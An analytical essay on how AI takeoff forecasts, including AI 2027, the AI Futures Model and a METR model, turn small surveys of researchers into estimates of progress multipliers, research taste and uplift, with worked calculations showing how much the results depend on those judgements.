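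This matters for takeoff forecasts because they give medians and 80% intervals, which are durations at fixed probabilities. Nobody has shown that the same effect applies to takeoff durations. If it does, the same people would forecast slower takeoffs when asked for the chance of a takeoff within one, three or ten years.

The definition of full automation made an even bigger difference. High-level machine intelligence meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", which meant that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. With the two formats combined, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

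Grace and colleagues find this surprising, since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and do not know what explains it. They mention several possibilities besides the choice of word:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go.
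- Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

Earlier questions may affect the answers of small panels too, since Forethought's interviewees discussed bottlenecks before giving an overall estimate. Thinking about a surgeon may have reminded the survey respondents of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the later date could be the better-informed one. The survey can't settle this, because the two questions differed in too many ways.

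The researchers also estimated how far their own area had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at the rate their answers implied, AI would reach human level in their areas in a median of 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations.

Other wording changes made little difference. Grace and colleagues asked three questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. When the question was about AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. The share was 51% for a version that counted only disasters caused by a failure to control AI, even though that narrower event can't be more probable. The difference is small enough to be chance. Even if it is real, it is much smaller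 than the 69-year gap between the answers for tasks and occupations, so the number of words changed doesn't reliably predict how much the answers will change.

The most extreme example comes from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100, cited by Bouchard (2025) in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The median was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered as a chance of 1 in X. The second version also listed the odds of some other events, such as being struck by lightning, so the examples may have caused some of the difference. People have particular trouble with very small probabilities, which a takeoff multiplier of 2 or 20 doesn't involve. But examples could influence multipliers too. A panelist who has just read about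 a 30-fold speed-up may well give a different answer from one who has just read about a 30% speed-up.

### A dispute over three scenarios

Bouchard mainly criticised a question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's repeated survey of AI experts and others. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, with no option for progress slower than the slow scenario. Even in that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to artificial general intelligence and argued that presenting it as the lower end of the scale could push respondents towards faster forecasts.

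Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so the slow one also covered anything slower. He said that LEAP had other questions covering a wider range of outcomes, and that adding more scenarios would tire respondents and lower the quality of their answers. Some people had told the institute that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that if the framing had a huge effect, the answers should conflict with those to LEAP's other questions, and he didn't think they did. He agreed that an option for slower progress might have improved the question.

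Bouchard answered that nobody can measure a framing effect from a single version of a question. That is correct, but it also means there is no evidence for Bouchard's own claim that the scenarios shifted the answers. Murphy said that the institute was testing for such effects within LEAP. The exchange does show that one reader can take a detailed description to mean near-general intelligence while another takes it to mean something that already exists. Milestones in takeoff models, such as the superhuman coder, also have long definitions, and panelists may interpret them differently without anyone noticing.

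Bouchard raised another problem with the question, which titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* examines in detail. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. This expert should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. Reading that answer as the expert's probability of rapid progress would overstate the probability by more than half.

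Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question took three and a half pages, mostly to describe the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what respondents should estimate. At least one experienced forecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. As a result, nobody knows which respondents predicted a share of panelists and which gave their own probability of rapid progress.

The institute corrected the report's description of the question to match what it had asked. It defended the format by saying that it can check in 2030 what panelists choose, and so can score and reward accurate forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, who worked on the report, also said the error did not greatly affect its results, because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. titotal agreed that scoring has value but recommended asking directly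 for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel, which the institute could score.

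## How did AI 2027 turn these answers into a forecast?

In the takeoff forecast for AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence if nobody added training compute. Their median was about a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced this forecast, but the earlier forecast records nearly every step from a panel's answers to a predicted date.

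The forecast's four milestones are the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher (far better at AI research than any human), and artificial superintelligence (much better than the best human at every cognitive task). For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the company's human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or extra chips. They then divided this time by the progress multiplier, which rises along the way. In an example Lifland gave on AXRP, work that would take humans three years takes 0.6 years at a multiplier of 5.

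Division works because the multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same stage, with the same discoveries left to make. Multiplying today's rate of progress by 5 would overstate future progress, because later discoveries are harder. Lifland told AXRP that the team had made this mistake in a separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median calendar time to the next milestone |
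|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of zero, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The survey answers affected the forecast mainly through the 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied it further to get the 250 and the 2,000, so an error in the 25 affects all three gaps.

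The 5 came from AI 2027's own guesses. It assumed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold, and estimated how much this would help a company whose experiments still take time to run. The largest expected gain was from shifting chips between projects. Today, giving the most important team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make its project only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, the same shift might make it about five times as fast. AI 2027 put the gain for the company as a whole at 1.5 to 3 times, and added smaller gains from experiments that use less compute, waste less of it and are more informative.

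Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that a factor of 5 would be hard to reach. Automating 80% of engineers' work would fall well short, it says, because five times as much talent yields much less than five times the progress. AI would have to automate far more of the research or help in other ways, such as choosing better experiments.

### Three calculations for one multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier in three ways. The first was the list of guessed gains that produced the discarded 417. It starts with the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and adds gains from shifting chips between projects, catching errors, running smaller experiments and running more informative ones. The 5 already includes gains of all four kinds. The four new entries are meant to come on top of those, but it is hard to say how much more a company could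 save in the same ways. The midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale multiply to about 12. Without these entries, the list would give about 30, close to the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made another estimate from the Slack poll on compute. If researchers think 30 times as fast while the company's chips stay the same, they have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking, so answers about losing compute can be used to estimate the benefit of faster thinking. The poll's median answer was that research with a tenth of the compute would go at 0.6 times its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 to allow for the greater compute needs of frontier research, then extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

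They then made three adjustments:

- They multiplied by 3 because the company would also have 30 times as many researchers. They arrived at this figure by brainstorming uses for the extra labour, such as watching experiments as they run and stopping the unpromising ones.
- They multiplied by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the best human researcher.
- They multiplied by a factor between about 0.25 and 0.95 because copies of the same AI would share its blind spots. They describe this range as a wild guess.

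The result was 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The last estimate began with the average of about 5 from Forethought's interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it because the multiplier covers only software, whereas the interviewees had estimated overall progress, about half of which comes from growth in training compute. They multiplied by 2.5 again because the copied employees in Forethought's scenario were of ordinary ability. This gives 25, and their simulation produced 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

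### Why the agreement is weak evidence

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the two survey-based estimates more reliable than the list, and wrote that the two had "surprisingly converged". Comparing the steps makes the agreement less impressive.

| Step | Estimate from the Slack poll | Estimate from Forethought's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast | 7 × 3 = 21 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
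| Every researcher as good as the best | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| Less diversity | × about 0.5 | Not included |
| Result | 26 | 25 (published as 24) |

Only the top row compares estimates based on separate evidence about the same situation, and those differ by a factor of two. The final estimates agree because only the Slack-based one includes a penalty for lost diversity. The workforce in Forethought's scenario is as diverse as the human one it replaces, but it would lose that diversity once every worker became a copy of an AI as good as the best researcher. The final estimates would be 26 and 12 if both included the penalty, and about 52 and 25 if neither did.

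Both estimates also use the same 2.5, which is derived from the eight-person survey. The survey's median answer was 6.25 for a company with all-best instead of all-median staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company, with its mix of abilities, is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root of 6.25. If the median had been 4, as they had guessed before seeing the answers, the 2.5 would have been 2. Both estimates would have been a fifth lower and agreed just as well, so their agreement doesn't show whether 2.5 is right.

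The doubling of Forethought's average is approximate too. If software accounts for half of progress and training compute keeps growing as before, software must improve 9 times as fast for overall progress to go 5 times as fast (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 = 5). Under Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms account for two thirds, software must improve 7 times as fast. Using 9 or 7 instead of the doubled average lowers the interview-based estimate to 22.5 or 17.5, respectively.

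*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the forecast for building one intuitive guess on another and estimating few quantities in more than one way. It argues that we should therefore be substantially less confident in the final result than in any single step. The 25 is one of the few numbers estimated in more than one way, but those estimates are less independent than they look.

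### What the Slack answers imply

The 0.4 is a corrected survey result. The forecast's text explains the correction, but the table summarising the calculation attributes the 40% to "a survey", so anyone who reads only the table will think respondents gave that answer.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also made a small arithmetic error. They extrapolated with a power law, in which every tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same factor. Their formula gives 0.26 for a thirtieth of the compute, but they print 0.22. The speed-up from faster thinking should therefore be 7.7 instead of 7, a difference that matters much less than the choice of 0.4. The table below applies the same power law to other answers and leaves the three later adjustments unchanged.

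| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed-up if everyone thinks 30 times as fast | Multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (lowest Slack answer) | 2.8 times | 10 |
| 0.4 (the forecast's assumption) | 7.7 times | 28 |
| 0.6 (median Slack answer) | 14 times | 52 |
| 1 (highest Slack answer) | 30 times | 110 |

The correction from 0.6 to 0.4 almost halves the multiplier and slows the forecast takeoff. The highest answer is the least relevant because it was about theoretical research. But even the answers about empirical work allow multipliers that differ severalfold. The forecast gives a range for each of the three later adjustments but no range for the 7.

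A single power law also doesn't fit the poll's medians, which imply a compute exponent of 0.07 when compute increases tenfold and 0.22 when it falls to a tenth. A CES function with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.63 can fit both. If thinking becomes 30 times faster, this function gives an 11-fold research speed-up, compared with 14-fold under the power law. It also limits the speed-up from faster thinking alone to about 38-fold. But two medians from such a small poll can't establish the shape of the curve, particularly beyond the range that respondents considered.

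Greenblatt's formula gives some outside support for the 0.4. It uses an exponent of 0.45 for experiment compute and implies a speed of 0.35 with a tenth of the compute. It also implies a 6.5-fold speed-up from 30-fold faster thinking. But his exponent, like the 0.4, is a judgement. With his alternative labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, the speed-up would be 2.8-fold or 11-fold.

After making the estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AI workers need no sleep, and they disagreed about whether to adjust for it. Lifland wanted to raise the 7 to about 10, which would have increased the Slack-based estimate from 26 to about 37. Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7, because working around the clock is less valuable than thinking faster and because the poll had asked only about a tenfold cut in compute. They were willing to extrapolate the answers to a 30-fold cut but thought 100-fold would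 be too far.

### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

The multiplier of 250 depends on the survey's median of 3.25 for research taste. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two median-to-best jumps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25, rounded the result to 10 and multiplied it by 25.

AI 2027 used the figure for taste rather than the 6.25 for all-round ability, because engineering would probably no longer hold research back by then. Squaring the answer magnifies any error in it. A median of 2 would have given a multiplier of 100 and a median of 5 would have given 625, and a panel of eight could easily be wrong by that much.

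The same survey therefore contributes a factor of 2.5 to the multiplier of 25 and a further factor of 10 to the multiplier of 250, for a combined factor of 25 out of the 250. It also influenced AI 2027's estimate of r, the returns to research effort. AI 2027 equated the step from an automated median researcher to the superhuman AI researcher with a roughly fivefold gain, and guessed that this step would take 0.6 doublings of cumulative research effort. A fivefold gain is about 2.3 doublings, so r is about 2.3 / 0.6, or roughly 4.

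The respondents had compared people, while the forecast applies their answer to AI systems far above the best person. Ryan Greenblatt defended an even larger extrapolation in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He thought the median employee of an AI company was probably 10 times worse at using compute than the best one, so an AI two jumps of that size above the best employee would be 100 times better. He considered this reasonable because he saw no sign of the gains slowing within the human range. His figure covers how well experiments are executed as well as taste. If it replaced 3.25 in the forecast, the multiplier would be 2,500 instead of 250.

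Greenblatt answered the post's version of the objection that a few tasks AI cannot speed up would hold back the rest. He said that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better than people at every research task, so the real constraint is compute. The post's author conceded that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones. The remaining question is how much more an AI with excellent research taste could learn from the same chips, and the main evidence for the forecast's answer is the survey's figure of 3.25.

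For the final multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superintelligence is 1.25 times as far beyond the superintelligent AI researcher as that researcher is beyond the superhuman AI researcher. If the earlier jump is a factor of 10, this one is 10^1.25, or about 18. They expected r to fall, so they reduced this factor to 8, which gives a final multiplier of 2,000. The 1.25 is partly based on a guess that expertise in AI research would transfer easily to other fields. When a commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* called this step under-argued, a member of the AI 2027 team gave two brief reasons for it and admitted that they had not got around to justifying it properly.

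Second Thoughts illustrates how an AI might achieve a 2,500-fold speed-up, the figure it takes from the end of the scenario. The AI could choose experiments 10 times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute. Second Thoughts says any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. But the exact value of the last multiplier makes little difference to the forecast. Keeping the factor of 18 would shorten the final gap from about 58 days to 45.

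### From multipliers to dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the human-only times as distributions, based almost entirely on judgement. To estimate the 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, they measured research in years of work at the 2025 rate. They assumed that the company would have accumulated 10 such years when AI matched its median researcher, and that people would need 5 more to reach the superhuman AI researcher. Those 5 years multiply the total by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total must then grow by 1.5 squared, from 15 to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

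The estimate for the second step depends heavily on the estimate for the first. If the first step took 10 years instead of 5, the second would take 60 instead of 19. The 80% interval for the first step was 1 to 25 years, so the interval for the second is 2.3 to 380 years. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask about human-only times.

In each run, the simulation draws a human-only time and raises the multiplier exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. If the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂ as the work proceeds, and people alone would need H years, the calendar time is:

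calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

With 19 human-only years and a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250, the formula gives 0.3 years, which matches the published median. It also comes close to the medians for the other two gaps. The forecast's 80% interval for this gap, 0.04 to 56 years, appears to contain a misprint, because the formula gives 0.04 to about 6. The smaller upper limit also fits the forecast's dates, which put the 90th percentile for the superintelligent AI researcher in 2034, seven years after the superhuman coder.

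Every run uses the same multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland had calculated wide intervals for some of them. They list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they had no time to model. The published date ranges therefore reflect uncertainty about how long people would take, but not about how much AI would speed them up.

This makes the ranges too narrow, though by less than one might expect. For the gap that starts at the superhuman AI researcher, the upper limit of the human-only time is already 165 times the lower limit. Adding the uncertainty in the Slack-based estimate of the multiplier would raise that ratio to roughly 260, if both quantities are lognormal and independent.

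The choice of multiplier has a clearer effect on the central forecast. With the main human-only estimates of 4, 19 and 95 years, the published multipliers give a takeoff of about 10 months. If the 25 changes and the two later multipliers change in proportion, while the 5 stays the same, the lowest Slack answer (a multiplier of 10) gives 20 months, the unadjusted median gives 6 and the highest answer gives 4. An 11-fold difference in the multiplier therefore changes the length of the takeoff only about fivefold, because the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 limits how quickly the first gap can close.

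### The case for using weak data

Kokotajlo and Lifland called the multiplier of 5 "just a guess" and said they didn't have time for both of them to estimate every parameter. Some values are Kokotajlo's and others are Lifland's. The result is closer to Kokotajlo's view, though both found it plausible.

The forecasters thought weak data were better than none, and the alternative they had supports that view. Without the surveys, their only calculation of the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher would have been the list that gave 417. If they had used that figure and raised the later multipliers in proportion, the central takeoff estimate would have shrunk from 10 months to about 10 weeks. The surveys gave them a reason to choose a much lower number, although they already distrusted the list and might have done so anyway. But the survey data could not show whether the right multiplier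 was closer to 10 or to 50.

The surveys had less influence on the scenario itself. Lifland told AXRP that by the time the takeoff forecast was ready, changing the story's takeoff speed would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. They used the forecast to help decide how to space the milestones, but otherwise mainly to explain the reasoning behind the story.

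## How do later takeoff models use staff estimates, and how much depends on them?

A takeoff model doesn't need a staff survey. In 2023, two years before AI 2027, Tom Davidson built a takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, largely from his own judgements. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on how much more effective compute the later AI needs. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. Nobody can measure this gap directly, so Davidson inferred it from evidence such as how much extra training compute an AI needs to improve from weak to expert play at Go. Outside reviewers then examined his reasoning.

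One review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, calls the gap probably the model's most important input and finds serious faults in the evidence for it. The reviewer argues that improvement at Go reveals little about the distance between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks. Davidson also averaged several lower bounds, when the largest would have been a better guide. His sensitivity analysis changed one parameter at a time from its default value, which can misrepresent how much a parameter matters. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets users run the model with their own values, describes that analysis as "superficial".

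The reviewer could find these faults because Davidson had published an argument for each number. A reviewer has much less to check when given a panel's median.

### What the AI Futures Model measures and what it guesses

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced AI 2027's fixed multipliers with a continuous simulation of coding, research taste and compute. The AI Futures Project says only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The table lists the main parameters, with Eli Lifland's medians where he gave them.

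| Quantity | Main basis | Value in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of coding time horizons | METR's measurements | 5.5 months |
| Time horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement | 125 years |
| Rate at which AI improves at research taste | How fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures | Varies by forecaster |
| Current coding uplift | Judgement | Like having 1.8 times as many engineers |
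| Research speed if coding labour were unlimited | Judgement | 2 to 201 times today's (90% interval) |
| Taste of a top researcher compared with a median one | Judgement and small surveys | 3.7 times |

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model extrapolates METR's trend until it reaches the horizon that the forecasters think an automated coder needs, so even the best-measured part of the model depends on a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo considers a 125-year horizon "complete overkill" and uses a shorter one.

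The 1.8 figure is a parallel labour acceleration. The model assumes that the serial acceleration is roughly the square root of this, or about 1.34. Lifland's median estimate was that AI made software progress only 1.1 times as fast, because research also needs compute and taste.

The model represents the trade-off between labour and compute with a CES function, with ρ at about −0.15, which makes the two slight complements. The forecasters set the function's shape partly by estimating how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute, a question also used in the Slack poll for AI 2027. They also estimated how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, which helps because the first estimate barely constrains the choice of formula. But no researcher has worked with unlimited coders, and an interval from 2 to 201 covers both a company that automated coding hardly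 helps and one that it transforms.

If the median is about 20, the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale, the function implies that a company with a tenth of its usual compute would run experiments at a little under 0.4 times its normal speed. AI 2027 had used 0.4, a judgement reached by lowering the poll's answer by hand. The new model has a better formula, but its value for this parameter is almost the same.

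Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR who wrote a summary of the model, questioned whether such estimates apply to a takeoff. The estimates are about human researchers who gain or lose resources, but a superhuman AI researcher might learn to run experiments that need less compute, or coordinate its copies better than a company coordinates its staff.

### Twelve people on research taste

Research taste has the largest effect on what happens after the automated coder arrives. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers, and that the top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile (about three standard deviations above the median), gets 3.7 times as much value from experiments as the median researcher. AI systems gain taste on the same scale at a steady rate as their effective compute grows, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of their experiments by about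 1.5.

Lifland checked this assumption against the answers of 12 survey respondents. He compared the rise in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the rise between the median and the top. If taste rises evenly, the ratio of the two is 1. The median ratio was 1.01 when "top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 when it meant the best of 100. For example, a respondent who thinks the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher would have a ratio of 1 if they also think the best has about 2.15 times the taste of a researcher at the 90th percentile.

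Lifland advised taking the result "with a huge grain of salt". Both sides of the comparison come from the same people's impressions, so the check can show that those impressions fit a smooth curve, but not that the best researcher is really 3.7 times as good. The 12 could also disagree widely and still produce a median ratio near 1. The check covers ability only up to that of the best human, while the model extends far beyond that level.

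Kwa's example was an AI nine standard deviations above the human median. That is three times the distance in the original question, so extrapolating means cubing the ratio of 3.7, which gives about 50. Kwa had "no idea" whether such an AI would find research ideas 50 times as good. Cubing also magnifies disagreements about the original answer.

| Top researcher's taste compared with the median (3 standard deviations) | At 6 standard deviations | At 9 standard deviations |
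|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 3.25 times (the AI 2027 survey's median) | 11 times | 34 times |
| 3.7 times (Lifland's median) | 14 times | 51 times |
| 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

Lifland replied that the model includes upper limits on taste, so the growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range. The limits make the highest values less extreme, but the forecasters have to choose them too, and a survey of human researchers contains no information about what they should be.

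Another objection, from a commenter on the model, is that taste is a set of habits learned from running experiments, and that these habits lose value as research moves into unfamiliar territory. Reading every textbook would then give an AI a head start but no lasting advantage, and its taste would depend on how many experiments it could run and how much it learned from each. If that is right, compute limits an AI's taste as well as the number of experiments it can run, and the difference in taste between two people who have worked in the same field for years is a poor guide to how much an AI's taste could improve.

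Kwa also thought the model might undervalue the best people, because it averages taste across the company even though a few researchers choose the direction for everyone else. Lifland agreed that a different kind of average would be a small improvement, and said the team had meant to make the change but ran out of time.

### How far the takeoff moves

The model's documentation gives a compact way to see what the taste ratio does. After AI has automated all research, and if only its taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes a certain multiple of the time the previous doubling took:

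b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here β measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and taste alone can drive an accelerating takeoff, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. The median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. At those values, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last.

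Because m is proportional to the logarithm of the taste ratio, we can calculate what value of m other survey answers would have given, with every other parameter unchanged.

| Top researcher's taste compared with the median | m | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.13 | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.25 times | 0.22 | 33% longer |
| 3.7 times | 0.25 | 20% longer |
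| 5.3 times | 0.32 | About the same |
| 10 times | 0.44 | 18% shorter |

In the median case, taste alone can cause an accelerating takeoff only if the best researcher is more than about 5.3 times as good as the median one. Estimates from 12 respondents can't settle whether that ratio is four or six. Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10, which also covers how well people execute experiments, is well above the threshold. The forecasters' simulations reflect some of this uncertainty, and 38% of those run with Lifland's parameters produce a taste-only singularity.

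A takeoff can still be fairly fast without one, because in this model compute keeps growing and better coding also contributes. Kwa reported that the median simulation took five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. He said the takeoff's length is most sensitive to how quickly AI gains taste as effective compute grows. But the factors he listed that could stretch it beyond six and a half years include three estimated mainly from people's opinions: the human taste ratio, the slowdown from losing nine tenths of the compute, and the speed with unlimited coders.

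Similar estimates can also lead to very different takeoff speeds in different models. AI 2027 used 3.25 for the taste ratio and the new model uses 3.7, which on its own should make takeoff faster. But takeoff was faster in AI 2027's model, where each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste, based on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures. Kokotajlo wrote in December that disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about individual parameters.

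The forecasters also adjust the model's output. Lifland raised the probability that superintelligence arrives within three years of the automated coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out. Kwa put Lifland's overall median at two years and Kokotajlo's at one and a half, compared with the model's five. An adjustment of that size can outweigh a large change in the surveyed parameters.

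By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changes to the taste parameters relied less on opinions about people and more on tests of AI. P-Zero Research, a new organisation, had a forthcoming evaluation of research taste that suggested faster progress. Lifland raised the taste ratio from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI gains taste from 2.1 to 2.3. In the formula above, these changes make each doubling take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the team giving his own values for the first time, chose 4.35 and 2.69, which would make each doubling about 8% shorter than the last if β stayed the same. Lifland's and Halstead's values are fairly close but fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and both forecasters were influenced by an evaluation that outsiders could not yet examine. The update also began to count the time a company needs to train a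 new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which slowed the takeoffs somewhat.

Halstead also adjusted the results by hand. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, to allow for delays the model may have missed. He capped many of the longest takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because automated chip production would probably shorten them.

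### Uplift in place of time horizons

Kwa thought that much of the AI Futures Model's complexity was unnecessary. He counted 33 parameters and, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), proposed a model with eight. Its core is a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (staff / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ

The fraction f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half the tasks, the company in effect has twice the staff. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve toward 1 without reaching it. Kwa derived the parameter ranges from other models and from "asking around". For January 2026 he put f between 0.25 and 0.5, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032.

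Kwa suggested asking company employees about their current uplift as one way to estimate f, alongside controlled experiments and records of how people use coding agents. In this model f corresponds to a parallel labour acceleration, so employees would have to report that specifically. If an employee reported a parallel speed-up of 2, f would be 0.5. If they meant a serial speed-up of 2 and the square-root rule holds, the parallel acceleration would be 4 and f would be 0.75.

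The current level of uplift has only a modest effect on the date, however. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at the rates Kwa assumed for January 2026. If that growth continued without acceleration, starting at f = 0.25 instead of 0.5 would delay 99% automation by about 15 months, using the middle of Kwa's range for how steeply automation rises with effective compute. Moving from one end of that range to the other would change the date by more than five years. METR's sensitivity analysis also found that the steepness of the curve and the diminishing returns to software research have much larger effects than the other parameters. Forecasters who rely on staff would therefore benefit more from a reliable series of estimates over time than from a single good estimate of current uplift.

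Kwa's model doesn't estimate research taste separately, and he regards the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of the takeoff that follows. A takeoff forecast can also be made without surveyed taste. Forethought's model has three main parameters, all estimated by its authors, including how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. Nobody has measured this distance either, so the forecast still relies on guesswork.

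Lifland and Kwa disagreed about whether uplift is a better basis for a model than time horizons. Kwa objected that nobody can say precisely what a time horizon of several years means. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder, and varying it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa expected even rough estimates of uplift to narrow that range a great deal. Lifland doubted it, because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that 99% automation would arrive before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than the model's results implied.

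To defend uplift, Kwa used the AI Futures Model's estimate of 1.6 for the start of 2026, which means AI could do 37.5% of the work. If the share had been at most 20% a year earlier, he argued, automation was rising steeply enough to count against the latest dates. Lifland then explained that the 1.6 on the model's website was out of date and should have been 1.8. That correction makes the rise in Kwa's calculation a third steeper. It strengthens Kwa's conclusion but also supports Lifland's doubts, because a small change to one person's guess moved the trend so much.

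After talking, they agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026, though they may have differed on how likely that was. The AI Futures Project already gave uplift the most weight in its mid-2026 update, which estimated the automated coder's date in three ways, by extrapolating uplift, time horizons and company revenue.

### Doubling "uplift minus one"

The simple version of the new method has three inputs: the current coding uplift, the uplift an automated coder would provide, and the time it takes for "uplift minus one" to double. An uplift of 1 means no gain from AI, so subtracting one leaves only the gain. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for current uplift, 20 for the automated coder and 5 months for the doubling time. With these values, "uplift minus one" has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

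| Current uplift | Months to the automated coder if "uplift minus one" doubles every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 24 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 21 |

The endpoint matters less than the other inputs. The automated coder's uplift is 32 in the full AI Futures Model's median case, but using 32 instead of 20 adds only three or four months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. This is an advantage over time horizons, where the forecasters' endpoints differ by many years of task length.

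Most of the evidence for the doubling time of "uplift minus one" came from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which gave an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4. "Uplift minus one" had therefore grown 12-fold, or by about 3.6 doublings, which is a doubling every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, which staff were using by the later survey, was ahead of the company's long-term trend in capabilities. Adjusting for this stretches the seven months to about a year and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower.

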